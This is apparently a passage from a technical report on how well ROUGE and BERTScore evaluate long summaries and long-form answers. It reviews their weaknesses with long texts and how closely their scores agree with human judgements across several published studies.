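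*References Matter* measured how this disagreement affects ROUGE by scoring human-written summaries against other human summaries of the same text. Across three collections, the average ROUGE-L was only 25 to 29 out of 100. On one set of news articles, the best- and worst-scoring human summaries of the same article were about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart on average. The gap between summaries by different programs was less than 20 points. Some of the human summaries may have been worse than others, since crowd workers wrote most of them, but quality alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between human summaries.

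The choice of reference also affected how the systems ranked. The researchers repeatedly picked one reference at random for each text and ranked the systems by ROUGE. Rankings from different draws were only weakly to moderately correlated, and some pairs were negatively correlated. A developer who compared two systems using one set of references could easily have reached the opposite conclusion with another.

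These references averaged at most about 50 words. A longer text has more words to count, which should make the score steadier, but its writer also makes more choices about what to include and how to arrange and phrase it. Two good 7,000-word reports could share little beyond the facts and the technical vocabulary. More references would help, but writing even one that long is expensive.

### Matches on common words

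Even unrelated English texts share many words. If "the" makes up 5% of each of two 500-word texts, they share about 25 instances of it, which adds about 0.05 to ROUGE-1. Longer texts also share more of the less common words. Two nine-word sentences will rarely both contain a word that appears once in every 500 words, but two 7,000-word reports will each contain it about 14 times, possibly in statements that contradict each other.

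Yang and Wan (2022), in *Investigating Metric Diversity for Evaluating Long Document Summarisation*, measured how much stopwords (common words such as "the", "of" and "is") contribute to ROUGE scores for summaries of scientific papers. The summaries were limited to 600 words. They took only the stopwords from each reference and scored this list as if it were a summary. It scored 0.50 on ROUGE-1 and 0.15 on ROUGE-2, higher than five real summarization programs, which scored 0.34 to 0.42 on ROUGE-1 and 0.07 to 0.13 on ROUGE-2.

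Such a list shows that a text with no content can outscore real summaries, and that small differences between systems may come from words that carry little information. It is not a practical way to cheat, because no program could produce it without seeing the reference. Removing stopwords before scoring would give this text a score of zero, but common technical terms would still match in any two texts about the same subject.

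### Order and false statements

ROUGE-1 ignores word order. If the reference reads "the Senate approved the bill and the House rejected it", a candidate that swaps "Senate" and "House" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score. Its ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores drop only to 0.78 and 0.80.

Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, tested this on machine-written summaries of British companies' annual reports, which average 52,000 tokens. They damaged the summaries in three ways, spreading the changes evenly through the text, and checked whether the original still scored higher than the damaged version:

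| Metric | Original scored higher after removing words | After swapping neighbouring words | After replacing words with a model's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 82.6% | 0% | 98.2% |
| ROUGE-2 | 95.8% | 100% | 99.0% |
| ROUGE-L | 92.2% | 97.8% | 99.0% |

The 0% follows from the formula, since swapping words doesn't change how often each one appears. ROUGE-1 probably missed some of the removed words because deleting a word that doesn't match the reference raises precision. The high figures for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L show only that the scores fell, and a drop of 0.001 would count as much as a drop of 0.1. The study did not include human judgements of how bad the damage was.

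Swapping neighbouring words also tests only local order. Moving whole paragraphs can make a long text hard to follow while leaving nearly all its pairs of adjacent words intact. Summaries of government reports average 547 words, which form 546 such pairs. If a summary of that length had ten paragraphs, rearranging them would change at most nine pairs.

ROUGE-L can be even less sensitive to the order of sentences. For texts of several sentences, Lin's formula compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence, collects all the matching words, and adds up the results. A matching sentence counts the same wherever it appears in the candidate, so reordering the paragraphs wouldn't change the score.

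A false statement also lowers ROUGE less in a longer text. Changing "rejected" to "approved" reduced ROUGE-1 from 1 to 0.89 in the nine-word example. In a 547-word candidate that otherwise matched its reference exactly, the same change would reduce it to 0.998, and in a 7,000-word report to 0.9999. Replacing a correct 20-word sentence in the 547-word text with an invented one would lower the score by at most 0.04. Choosing another reference changes the score far more.

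ROUGE doesn't use the source text, so a correct detail that the reference leaves out lowers precision as much as an invented one. Factual errors can be common. In 2019, Kryściński and colleagues checked 200 machine-written news summaries by hand and found factual errors in 60. Current models are far better, but a high ROUGE score still doesn't show that a summary is free of such errors.

### A test with long answers

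Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) demonstrate these problems best, in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. They built a program that used passages from Wikipedia to write paragraph-length answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The program took first place on the public leaderboard, which measured answer quality with ROUGE-L. Each question had about 12 human-written answers. The leaderboard scored a program's answer against each of them and kept the highest score.

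The researchers then scored two kinds of useless answer. One was the question itself, copied five times. The other was a random answer to a different question. They also scored human answers against other human answers to the same question. The table gives ROUGE-L out of 100:

| Answer | Validation questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
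| RAG (an earlier program) | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR (an earlier program) | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| The researchers' program | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 | not available |
| The two most similar human answers | 26.2 | not available |

Copying the question and giving a random answer are both useless responses, but both scored higher than RAG, and copying the question also scored higher than BART + DPR on the validation questions. A random answer got about two thirds of the best program's score. That program's answers also had higher ROUGE scores than human answers. But volunteers who compared its answers with the longest human ones preferred the human answer in 68% of 203 judgements and the program's in 14%, and called the rest ties.

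The human scores may be somewhat too low, because people on Reddit can see earlier answers and may avoid repeating them, which would reduce the overlap between references compared with independently written ones. This doesn't explain why the useless answers scored so well.

The researchers also scored shortened versions of the program's answers. The complete answers averaged 187 tokens and scored 24.4. The first half scored 23.4, only one point lower and still above the longest human answer, and the first tenth scored 17.4. Repeating that first tenth to the original length raised its score only to 18.2, so length alone was not enough for a high score.

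Another experiment replaced the Wikipedia passages that the program had found with random ones. ROUGE-L barely changed, falling from 24.4 to 24.2. Volunteers didn't see much difference either, preferring the answers based on the intended passages in 40% of cases and those based on random passages in 33%. ROUGE-L correctly rated the answers as about equally good, but neither the score nor the volunteers' preferences would have revealed that the program made little use of its sources if the researchers hadn't tried random passages.

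Human evaluation was also difficult, because most of the volunteers were computer science students who often didn't know enough about the topic to judge whether an answer was correct. They took about two minutes per pair of answers and found an answer especially hard to judge when it was partly right but contradicted or repeated itself. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer conclude that human evaluation is still necessary but needs simpler tasks, such as judging a text one sentence at a time.

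### Differences between settings and software

A ROUGE-1 score in a paper may be precision, recall or F1. The software may also have stemmed words, removed stopwords or shortened the candidates before scoring them. If we remove "the", "after" and "a" from the committee example, the false candidate's ROUGE-1 falls from 0.89 to 0.80 and the true one's from 0.22 to 0. The false candidate still scores higher, but neither score is comparable with the earlier ones.

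Programs also differ in how they combine scores from several references. Suppose a candidate scores 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 against three references. Taking the highest score gives 0.50, and taking the mean gives 0.40. Lin's package leaves out each reference in turn, takes the highest remaining score, and averages the results, which gives 0.47. Lin did this so that human summaries, each scored against the other references, could be compared with machine summaries on equal terms.

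ROUGE-L can differ even more, because some software treats a text as one long sentence instead of comparing it sentence by sentence. Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the budget. Members then went home." and the candidate has the same two sentences in reverse order. Lin's formula for longer texts gives a score of 1. Treating each text as one long sentence gives 0.56, because the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order is the five-word sentence, out of nine words in total.

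Three papers used different ROUGE settings and reported different ROUGE-1 recall for the same system, the best official entry in the 2004 evaluation: 30.8%, 38.3% and 39.1%. The highest and lowest scores differ by more than 8 points, nearly three times the improvement in recall that *STRUCTSURVEY* reports. Comparing a new score with one copied from an older paper is therefore risky. A fair comparison requires scoring both systems' texts with the same software and settings.

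### Where ROUGE is useful

ROUGE has stayed popular partly for good reasons. *References Matter* lists its simplicity, modest computing needs, reproducibility and relative ease of use in different languages. Anyone can also see exactly which words produced a score. A language model's score is harder to explain and may change when a company updates the model.

This makes ROUGE a reasonable way for developers to detect faults. If a change to a program makes it return empty or badly shortened summaries, the average score will probably fall, as it did when Krishna, Roy and Iyyer kept only the first tenth of each answer. A developer can then read some of the summaries to find out what went wrong. But a steady score doesn't show that the summaries are still good.

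ROUGE is also better suited to extractive summaries, which copy sentences from the source, than to abstractive ones, which reword the content. Yang and Wan note that most summarization programs were extractive when Lin designed ROUGE. If the reference also uses the source's wording, a long match usually means that the program and the reference's writer selected the same passage. Copied sentences can mislead when they lose their context, but they are less likely than reworded ones to contain invented facts.

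Zmandar and colleagues had no summaries of the annual reports by financial experts to use as references, so they used sections of the reports, such as the letter to shareholders. The program's task was therefore close to finding the right section, and counting shared words is a sensible way to check that. Counting shared words is much less suitable for a research report that draws on dozens of papers and explains them in its own words.

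## BERTScore: matching words by meaning

BERTScore gives a candidate credit for words that are close in meaning to those in the reference, even if they are not identical. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (*BERTScore*, 2019) illustrate the need for this with the reference "people like foreign cars". Metrics that count shared words score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". ROUGE-1, for example, gives the first sentence 0.44 and the paraphrase 0.25.

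Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on translated sentences and image captions, which are rarely longer than a line or two. Other researchers have since applied it to summaries of scientific papers, annual reports and whole books.

### How the scores work

BERTScore first uses a language model called an encoder to convert each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The metric is named after the encoder BERT, but the default for English is a later version called RoBERTa-large. The encoder takes the surrounding text into account, so "bank" gets one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan".

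The software then calculates the cosine similarity between every reference token and every candidate token. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Finally, each token is paired with the most similar token in the other text:

recall = average, over all reference tokens, of the highest similarity to any candidate token

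precision = average, over all candidate tokens, of the highest similarity to any reference token

F1 combines the two in the same way as for ROUGE.

Here is an invented example with three reference tokens and two candidate tokens:

| | Candidate token 1 | Candidate token 2 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Reference token 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reference token 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
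| Best match | 0.9 | 0.8 | |

Recall is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.73, precision is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, and F1 is 0.79. Candidate token 1 is the best match for two reference tokens. ROUGE doesn't allow this, since it counts each occurrence of a word only once.

### Rare words

Users can choose to give rare words more weight. A token's weight is −log(p), where p is the share of references that contain it. A token in every reference gets a weight of 0, and a token in 1% of them gets 4.6. If the third reference token in the example were "the", with a weight of 0, and the other two had equal weights, recall would rise from 0.73 to 0.85.

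For image captions, weighting raised the correlation between recall and human judgement from 0.888 to 0.917. In translation it sometimes helped a little and sometimes not at all, so Zhang and colleagues left it out of most of their experiments. It is probably less useful for long texts, because a long reference contains more of the vocabulary, so more words get weights near 0. The PyPI documentation for Zhang and colleagues' software, *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, also warns that the weights become inaccurate when there are few references.

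### Rescaling

Raw scores are hard to interpret because even unrelated sentences score high. According to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, scores from RoBERTa-large often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. To spread them out, Zhang and colleagues paired sentences at random, a million pairs for each language and encoder, and used the average score of these pairs as a baseline, b:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

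With a baseline of 0.7, the software rescales the example's precision, recall and F1 (0.787 before rounding) separately, to 0.50, 0.11 and 0.29. Calculating F1 from the rescaled precision and recall would give 0.18 instead.

The real baseline for English is higher. In an example from the software's documentation, an F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759 after rescaling, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. A score of 0.76 is therefore very good if it is rescaled but worse than the average for two unrelated sentences if it is raw, so papers need to report which one they used. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of systems.

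### What BERTScore improves

BERTScore is clearly better than counting shared words for evaluating single sentences. Zhang and colleagues compared it with BLEU, the standard word-counting metric for translation. For individual sentences translated from German into English, Kendall's τ with human judgements was 0.550 for BERTScore and 0.415 for BLEU. BERTScore also did better on translations into English from the other six languages they tested.

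BERTScore also avoids one of ROUGE's worst errors on longer texts. Yang and Wan calculated a BERTScore of 0.738 for the list of stopwords that outscored real summaries on ROUGE-1, well below the 0.802 to 0.830 of the summarization programs.

### Opposites, names and numbers

Words with similar vectors can have opposite meanings. Encoders learn by predicting hidden words from their context, and "approved" and "rejected" fit into many of the same sentences. BERTScore can therefore score "spending plan" as close to "budget" in the committee example, but it may also treat "approved" as a near-match for "rejected".

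Zhang and colleagues tested swapped words with pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase above a false one, where 0.5 is chance:

| | Ordinary pairs of questions | Pairs with swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BERT trained on ordinary pairs | 0.963 | 0.351 |
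| BERT trained on both kinds | not reported | 0.831 |

BERTScore is more robust than other metrics, as Zhang and colleagues say, but a score of 0.685 means that it still scores the false paraphrase higher in nearly a third of comparisons.

*BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of translation errors that distort the emotion of a text, concludes that BERTScore does not adequately penalise replacing a word with its exact opposite. Real translations from Arabic and Spanish with critical errors of this kind averaged only about 8 points lower than those without.

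He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, damaged human-written texts in many ways and checked whether the average score fell. BERTScore passed their negation test, which turned statements such as "she went" into "she did not go". But a metric passes if its average falls at all, even if some damaged texts score higher than the originals. In one example, changing "seven" to "eight" raised BERTScore by 0.28%.

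Results for individual texts are much worse. When Zmandar and colleagues damaged summaries of annual reports, BERTScore often preferred the damaged version:

| Damage | BERTScore: original scored higher | ROUGE-2: original scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Removing words | 60.8% | 95.8% |
| Swapping neighbouring words | 63.0% | 100% |
| Replacing words with a model's guesses | 66.8% | 99.0% |

The last row is the least worrying, because some of the model's guesses may have been good replacements. It is more worrying that BERTScore detected the removal or swapping of words at regular intervals only somewhat more often than chance. The references were sections of the reports, which favours exact matching, so the gap might be smaller for reworded summaries.

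### Missing endings and invented facts

BERTScore failed another of He and colleagues' tests, in which they cut off the ends of news summaries. Recall fell, as it should, but precision rose enough to cancel the loss, so F1 did not fall consistently. They suspect this is because different people's summaries of an article resemble each other more at the beginning than at the end. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L failed this test too.

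They recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight. Recall can't be used alone, though, because copying the source text raises it. When they submitted the whole news article as its own summary, recall was 0.332, compared with 0.266 for a human-written summary. F1 was lower for the copied article (0.065) than for the human summary (0.223).

Like ROUGE, BERTScore ignores the source, so it can't distinguish an invented fact from a true one that the reference leaves out. The high baseline also means that an invented fact barely lowers the raw score. Suppose a 400-word candidate matches its reference perfectly, and somebody replaces 20 of its words with an invented sentence that matches no better than unrelated text, at about 0.83. The raw score would fall from 1 to 0.99. After rescaling, it would be 0.95, about the same as ROUGE-1 if none of the invented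 words matched.

### The order of an argument

The matching step ignores where tokens are, so order affects the score only through the vectors, which depend on the surrounding text. This was enough for BERTScore to pass He and colleagues' test of switching sentences, but their texts had only about three to seven sentences. Moving a paragraph in a long report leaves most words next to the same neighbours, so their vectors should change much less. An argument that gives its conclusion before its evidence could therefore score nearly as well as one in the right order.

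### The input limit

BERT and RoBERTa can process only 512 tokens at a time, including two markers that the software adds. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) explains that BERT learned a separate code for each position up to 512 and has none for later positions. Without these codes, it would treat the text as an unordered collection of words.

The original BERTScore software cuts off everything after 510 tokens. Another widely used program, described in TorchMetrics' *BERT Score*, trims long texts to 512 tokens by default.

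In English, 510 tokens are roughly 370 words. The default software scores only the first 5% of a typical research report of 9,600 tokens. Two reports with the same opening page would get the same score even if one later contradicted itself or ended in gibberish.

The limit also affects many summaries. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (2023) reports that 31% of the summaries in one collection of medical notes had more than 512 tokens. The paper splits long texts into segments of up to 512 tokens, with an overlap of 100, encodes each segment separately and then joins the results. Every token then counts, but the encoder still can't connect a word to anything outside its segment. If the segments didn't overlap, rearranging them would leave the score unchanged.

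### Near-matches and narrow differences

Each token also has more chances of a good match in a longer text. Suppose each candidate token has a 1% chance of closely matching a particular reference token, independently of the others. The reference token would have a close match in about 10% of ten-token candidates, but in 99% of 500-token candidates. Real tokens aren't independent, but a longer candidate still makes a close match more likely. If a long candidate covers the same subject as the reference, nearly every reference word will have a similar word to match, whether or not the two texts agree.

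Yang and Wan's scores for summaries of scientific papers show how little separates good texts from bad ones:

| Summary | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Three random sentences from the paper | 0.807 |
| Ten random sentences from the paper | 0.814 |
| Weakest program (Bigbird-Pegasus) | 0.802 |
| Best program (BART) | 0.830 |
| Sentences chosen by comparing the paper with the reference | 0.852 |

One program scored below three random sentences, and the best program beat ten random sentences by only 0.016. Random sentences from the right paper are on topic, so they should score some points. But a user who saw only a score of 0.81 couldn't tell whether a program had summarized the paper or picked sentences at random.

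Rescaling doesn't solve this, because it enlarges the noise as much as the real differences. Its baseline also comes from single sentences. If Yang and Wan used the default English encoder, whose baseline is about 0.83, rescaling would put every program at or below zero, the score meant for unrelated text.

### The effect of length on BookSum scores

*BookSum* (2021), a collection of summaries of literary works, reports that BERTScore falls as references get longer. The table shows the results for one system, a version of the T5 language model trained on BookSum's paragraphs:

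| | Paragraphs | Chapters | Whole books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reference length (tokens) | 41 | 505 | 1,167 |
| BERTScore | 0.212 | 0.152 | 0.074 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

BERTScore fell by about two thirds while ROUGE-1 nearly doubled, so at least one of them must be a poor measure of how quality changed with length. *BookSum* suggests that BERTScore may not suit long summaries that heavily reword their source.

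Other causes besides length are possible. The system made its chapter and book summaries by combining paragraph summaries, which probably produced worse texts. Human ratings of coherence fell slightly, from 4.09 for paragraphs to 3.91 for books. The average book reference is also more than twice as long as the default software can process.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) later checked whether length explained their book-summarizing system's scores on BookSum. Longer summaries scored only slightly lower, with correlations between length and score of −0.02 to −0.15 for three versions of the system. Adjusting the best version's score to the average length of the references lowered it from 0.182 to 0.174, still far above the 0.060 they list for T5.

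This supports their comparison with T5, but it doesn't contradict *BookSum*. Wu and colleagues compared longer and shorter candidates for whole books, while *BookSum* compared paragraphs, chapters and books, whose references differ greatly in length. The input limit may also have hidden an effect, because the three versions' summaries averaged 655 to 806 tokens and default software would have cut most of them to the same 510 tokens before scoring. It is best not to compare BERTScores from collections with very different text lengths.

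### Newer encoders

Encoders that accept longer inputs can remove the cut-off. Later versions of the BERTScore software support Longformer, according to Ecosyste.ms' *BERT score for text generation*, a copy of the software's documentation. *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text* (2024) used Longformer to score translations of up to 4,096 tokens, but had to calculate its own baseline. That length is still less than half of a typical research report.

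However long the texts are, BERTScore matches each token with the most similar token anywhere in the other text, and a longer text offers more possible matches. It does not use the source document.

Training on a specific type of error may help a metric detect it. In the earlier test, BERT did much better on swapped words after training on examples of them. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) retrained BLEURT, another metric built on BERT, to recognize negation. The retrained version was much more sensitive to negated sentences but still didn't detect swapped words.

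## How well ROUGE and BERTScore agree with human judgement on long texts

ROUGE, which counts shared words, and BERTScore, which matches words by meaning, could be useful despite their weaknesses if their scores usually agreed with human judgements. Researchers have tested this on summaries of stories, scientific papers, government reports, patents and political debates, and on answers to questions. The correlations between the metrics' scores and human judgements range from slightly negative to about 0.8. Much of this variation comes from the design of the tests, especially the choice of texts to compare.

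The source texts in these tests are often long, but most of the candidate texts are only a few hundred words, so applying the results to a 7,000-word research report requires some extrapolation.

### Summaries of short stories

In *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) ran one of the most careful tests of this agreement. They hired writers to read science fiction stories of about 5,200 words and answer five questions about each, including one about the plot. Four writers answered each question, producing four reference answers of about 240 words each.

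Some of the same writers then rated 300 summaries of 20 stories, 100 written by people and 200 by two programs. Three writers who had read the story scored each summary from 1 to 100. One program, BART, could process only 1,024 tokens, less than a fifth of a typical story. The other, BART+DPR, first searched the whole story for sentences relevant to the question.

| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Human rating of overall quality |
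|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 40.2 | 85.3 | 18.1 |
| BART+DPR | 41.5 | 85.5 | 27.9 |
| Human | 46.6 | 86.2 | 91.3 |

Both metrics ranked the three sets of summaries in the same order as people did, but understated the gaps between them. People rated the human summaries 63 points higher than BART+DPR's, while ROUGE-1 differed by 5 points and BERTScore by less than 1. A program that had seen only the beginning of the story got a ROUGE-1 score not far below a person's.

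The comparison slightly favours the programs, because each summary was given its highest score against any single reference, and the programs' summaries had four references while each human summary had only the other three. The extra reference probably made a difference of less than a point, since taking the highest of four ROUGE-1 scores instead of their average added only 3.6 points for BART+DPR.

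Wang and colleagues also calculated Pearson correlations between the metrics and the ratings of overall quality:

| Metric | Program summaries | Human summaries | All summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

None of the correlations within the two groups is statistically significant. With 200 program summaries, chance could move a correlation by about 0.14 in either direction, so a weak relationship is possible but a strong one is unlikely. A correlation is harder to detect among the human summaries, because nearly all of them were good and so differed little in quality. A lack of variation is a less convincing explanation for the program summaries, since people preferred BART+DPR to BART on 70% of examples.

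Extra references made little difference to the correlations. Kryściński and colleagues had found the same for news summaries. In their study, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and people's ratings of relevance was 0.07 with one reference, 0.03 with five and 0.05 with ten.

### How combining groups raises a correlation

The correlations for all 300 summaries are high because the human summaries had both higher scores and much higher ratings. An invented example shows how this can happen even when a metric is useless within each group:

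| Summaries | Metric scores | Human ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three by programs | 37, 38, 39 | 40, 50, 40 | 0 |
| Three by people | 41, 42, 43 | 80, 90, 80 | 0 |
| All six | 37, 38, 39, 41, 42, 43 | 40, 50, 40, 80, 90, 80 | 0.90 |

With x for the metric's scores, y for the ratings, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, the Pearson correlation is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

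Within each group, the summaries with the lowest and highest metric scores have the same rating, so their contributions to the numerator cancel out. In the combined set, every program summary is below average on both measures and every human summary is above average on both, so all six products are positive. They add up to 240, and the denominator is √(28 × 2,533), or about 266, which gives a correlation of 0.90.

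The high figure is correct, since the metric does separate the two groups. That separation would help someone filter out very bad summaries, but it wouldn't help a developer choose between two summaries that score 41 and 43.

### Small differences between systems

Developers mostly compare systems that are close in quality. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found that recent papers reported an average improvement of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on a standard collection of news articles. They then checked whether people would rank two systems with such a small difference in score in the same order as ROUGE.

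They used two sets of human judgements of news summaries. One was SummEval, with 16 systems, and the other was REALSumm, with 25. The table gives Kendall's τ at the system level:

| Metric and collection | All pairs of systems | Only pairs with close scores |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 |

"Close" means a difference of up to 0.5 points for ROUGE-1. For BERTScore, it means the closest fifth of all pairs, which differed by up to about 0.2 points.

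Sixteen systems make 120 pairs, so a fifth of them is only 24. On 24 pairs, a τ of 0.08 corresponds to 13 ordered correctly and 11 incorrectly. BERTScore's 0.42 corresponds to 17 correct and 7 incorrect, which is better, but a developer relying on it would still be misled on nearly a third of the pairs.

Any imperfect metric will rank systems little better than chance if the differences between them are small enough. The result matters because researchers were publishing half-point improvements as progress. Differences of 5 to 10 ROUGE points usually matched people's ranking, and these pairs account for most of ROUGE's correlation over all pairs. Deutsch and colleagues also point out that steady gains over several years probably reflect better systems, even if many of the individual gains are not real.

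The researchers are cautious about their figures because few pairs of systems were close and human rankings of close systems are uncertain. The summaries were also short, but the narrow range of scores in *SQuALITY* suggests that the same problem affects summaries of longer sources.

### Relevance and factual consistency

In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) tested the metrics separately on relevance, which is close to coverage, and factual consistency, their term for faithfulness. They used scientific papers from arXiv and US government reports, with documents in each collection averaging more than 6,000 tokens. Twelve versions of two summarization programs, BART and PEGASUS, produced 204 summaries for each collection, and three people judged all of them.

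For relevance, people estimated what share of the reference's main ideas each summary contained. For factual consistency, they checked every sentence against the source and calculated the share without errors. The table shows Pearson correlations:

| Metric | Relevance, papers | Relevance, government reports | Factual consistency, papers | Factual consistency, government reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
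| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.14 | 0.43 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.38 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.09 | 0.00 |

ROUGE-1 had the highest correlation with relevance of the 14 metrics that Koh and colleagues tested, but a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in relevance, and 0.53 for about 28%. Koh and colleagues are therefore too generous when they conclude that researchers can rely on ROUGE to compare how relevant such summaries are.

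The definition of relevance also favoured metrics that use a reference. People counted ideas from the reference, and ROUGE counts words from it. Including an important point missing from the reference would not have raised either score. The metrics' agreement with human judgement might have been lower if people had judged the summaries by the source alone.

None of the correlations with factual consistency was statistically significant. Some metrics that compare a summary with its source did better. The best of them, a version of BARTScore, uses a language model to estimate how likely the summary is, given the source. Its correlations with factual consistency were 0.32 for papers and 0.51 for government reports.

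The study also shows what can happen when developers pursue a higher ROUGE score. Half of the programs received the beginning of the source, and the other half received sentences the researchers picked for sharing the most word pairs with the reference. This isn't possible in normal use, when no reference exists, but it shows the best that a system built to maximize ROUGE could do. The programs given the selected sentences had higher ROUGE scores and generally wrote more relevant summaries, but they often made more factual errors. Koh and colleagues suspect that the selected sentences were harder to understand out of context.

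On government reports, the version with the highest ROUGE-1 score (63.5) also had the fewest summaries with errors, but 60% of its summaries still contained at least one error.

### Answers to questions

Long answers are harder than summaries to compare with a reference, because people can answer an open question in many ways. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. Some pairs had two human answers, and the others had one by a human and one by GPT-3. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

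In fields with more than one expert, agreement between experts ranged from a kappa of 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in how experts weighed qualities such as completeness and ease of understanding.

The researchers then measured how often each metric gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred. They added comparisons from two earlier projects, WebGPT (an OpenAI program that answered questions using web pages) and the study by Krishna, Roy and Iyyer. The last column shows how often always picking the longer answer would be right. Random choices would be right about half the time.

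| Comparisons | Pairs | ROUGE | BERTScore | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in seven fields | 129 | 58% | 57% | 68% |
| WebGPT: human and model answers | 637 | 53% | 57% | 52% |
| WebGPT: two model answers | 1,923 | 53% | 51% | 57% |
| Krishna, Roy and Iyyer: human and model answers | 419 | 43% | 46% | 61% |
| Krishna, Roy and Iyyer: two model answers | 370 | 52% | 61% | 48% |

The metrics could score only 109 of the experts' 129 pairs, because the other 20 were history questions with no spare answer to use as a reference. With so few pairs, 58% is too close to chance to mean much. BERTScore's 61% in the last row is clearly better than chance, but its accuracy was only 51% on the much larger set of WebGPT pairs. Length isn't a reliable guide either, since its accuracy ranged from 48% to 68%.

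ROUGE and BERTScore both did worse than chance when used to choose between human and model answers in Krishna, Roy and Iyyer's data. People preferred the human answer in 81% of these pairs, but both metrics more often scored the model's answer higher.

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test with 7,323 comparisons in English and Chinese. It deliberately compares answers of similar quality and lets experts declare a tie. Averaged over the two languages, ROUGE matched the experts in 52.6% of comparisons and BERTScore in 53.3%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because the metrics rarely give two answers exactly the same score and so get nearly all the experts' ties wrong.

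The experts in *LFQA-E* based their choices on how much key information from a reference each answer contained. This should have helped ROUGE and BERTScore, as it probably did in Koh and colleagues' study, but their results were still poor. The pairs of answers may have been very difficult to judge, since even the best language model in the main comparison, o1-mini, averaged only 60.9%.

*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that agreement with human judgement depends heavily on the type of question. People rated 2,079 answers by seven language models for correctness and informativeness. The questions came from three collections: ASQA, which has ambiguous factual questions; ANTIQUE, which has open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers; and WikiEval, which has factual questions based on Wikipedia pages.

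The paper reports a correlation for each model and a row labelled "Average". This row can't be the mean of the seven models' results. For one model judge on ANTIQUE, the "average" is 0.83, although none of the seven figures is above 0.75. It is more likely to be a single correlation over all the models' answers. The table shows it next to the actual means, using Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the scores:

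| Collection | Answers | ROUGE-L: mean of seven models | ROUGE-L: "Average" row | BERTScore: mean of seven models | BERTScore: "Average" row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 343 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| ANTIQUE | 1,386 | 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| WikiEval | 350 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The metrics agreed fairly well with human judgement on WikiEval, probably because a factual question with a definite answer has fewer good answers that differ from the reference. They were almost useless on ANTIQUE, where people can give different but equally good advice.

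If the "Average" row does combine all the answers, then ANTIQUE shows the opposite of *SQuALITY*. BERTScore was almost uncorrelated with people's ratings within any one model's answers, but negatively correlated with them once the models were combined. This would happen if the models that people rated higher tended to get lower BERTScores. Length may be the reason, because Xian and colleagues found that longer answers got lower scores on both metrics, while people's ratings on ANTIQUE seem to have risen somewhat with length.

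The study reports 4,158 human ratings, which works out to one for each quality of each answer, so there is no way to tell how often a second person would have agreed.

### Studies with higher correlations

The best results for both metrics on long sources come from French political debates. Rennard, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *FREDSum*, had people rate summaries of 50 debates from 1 to 5. The debates in their collection average about 2,600 words. The Pearson correlations were:

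| Quality | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
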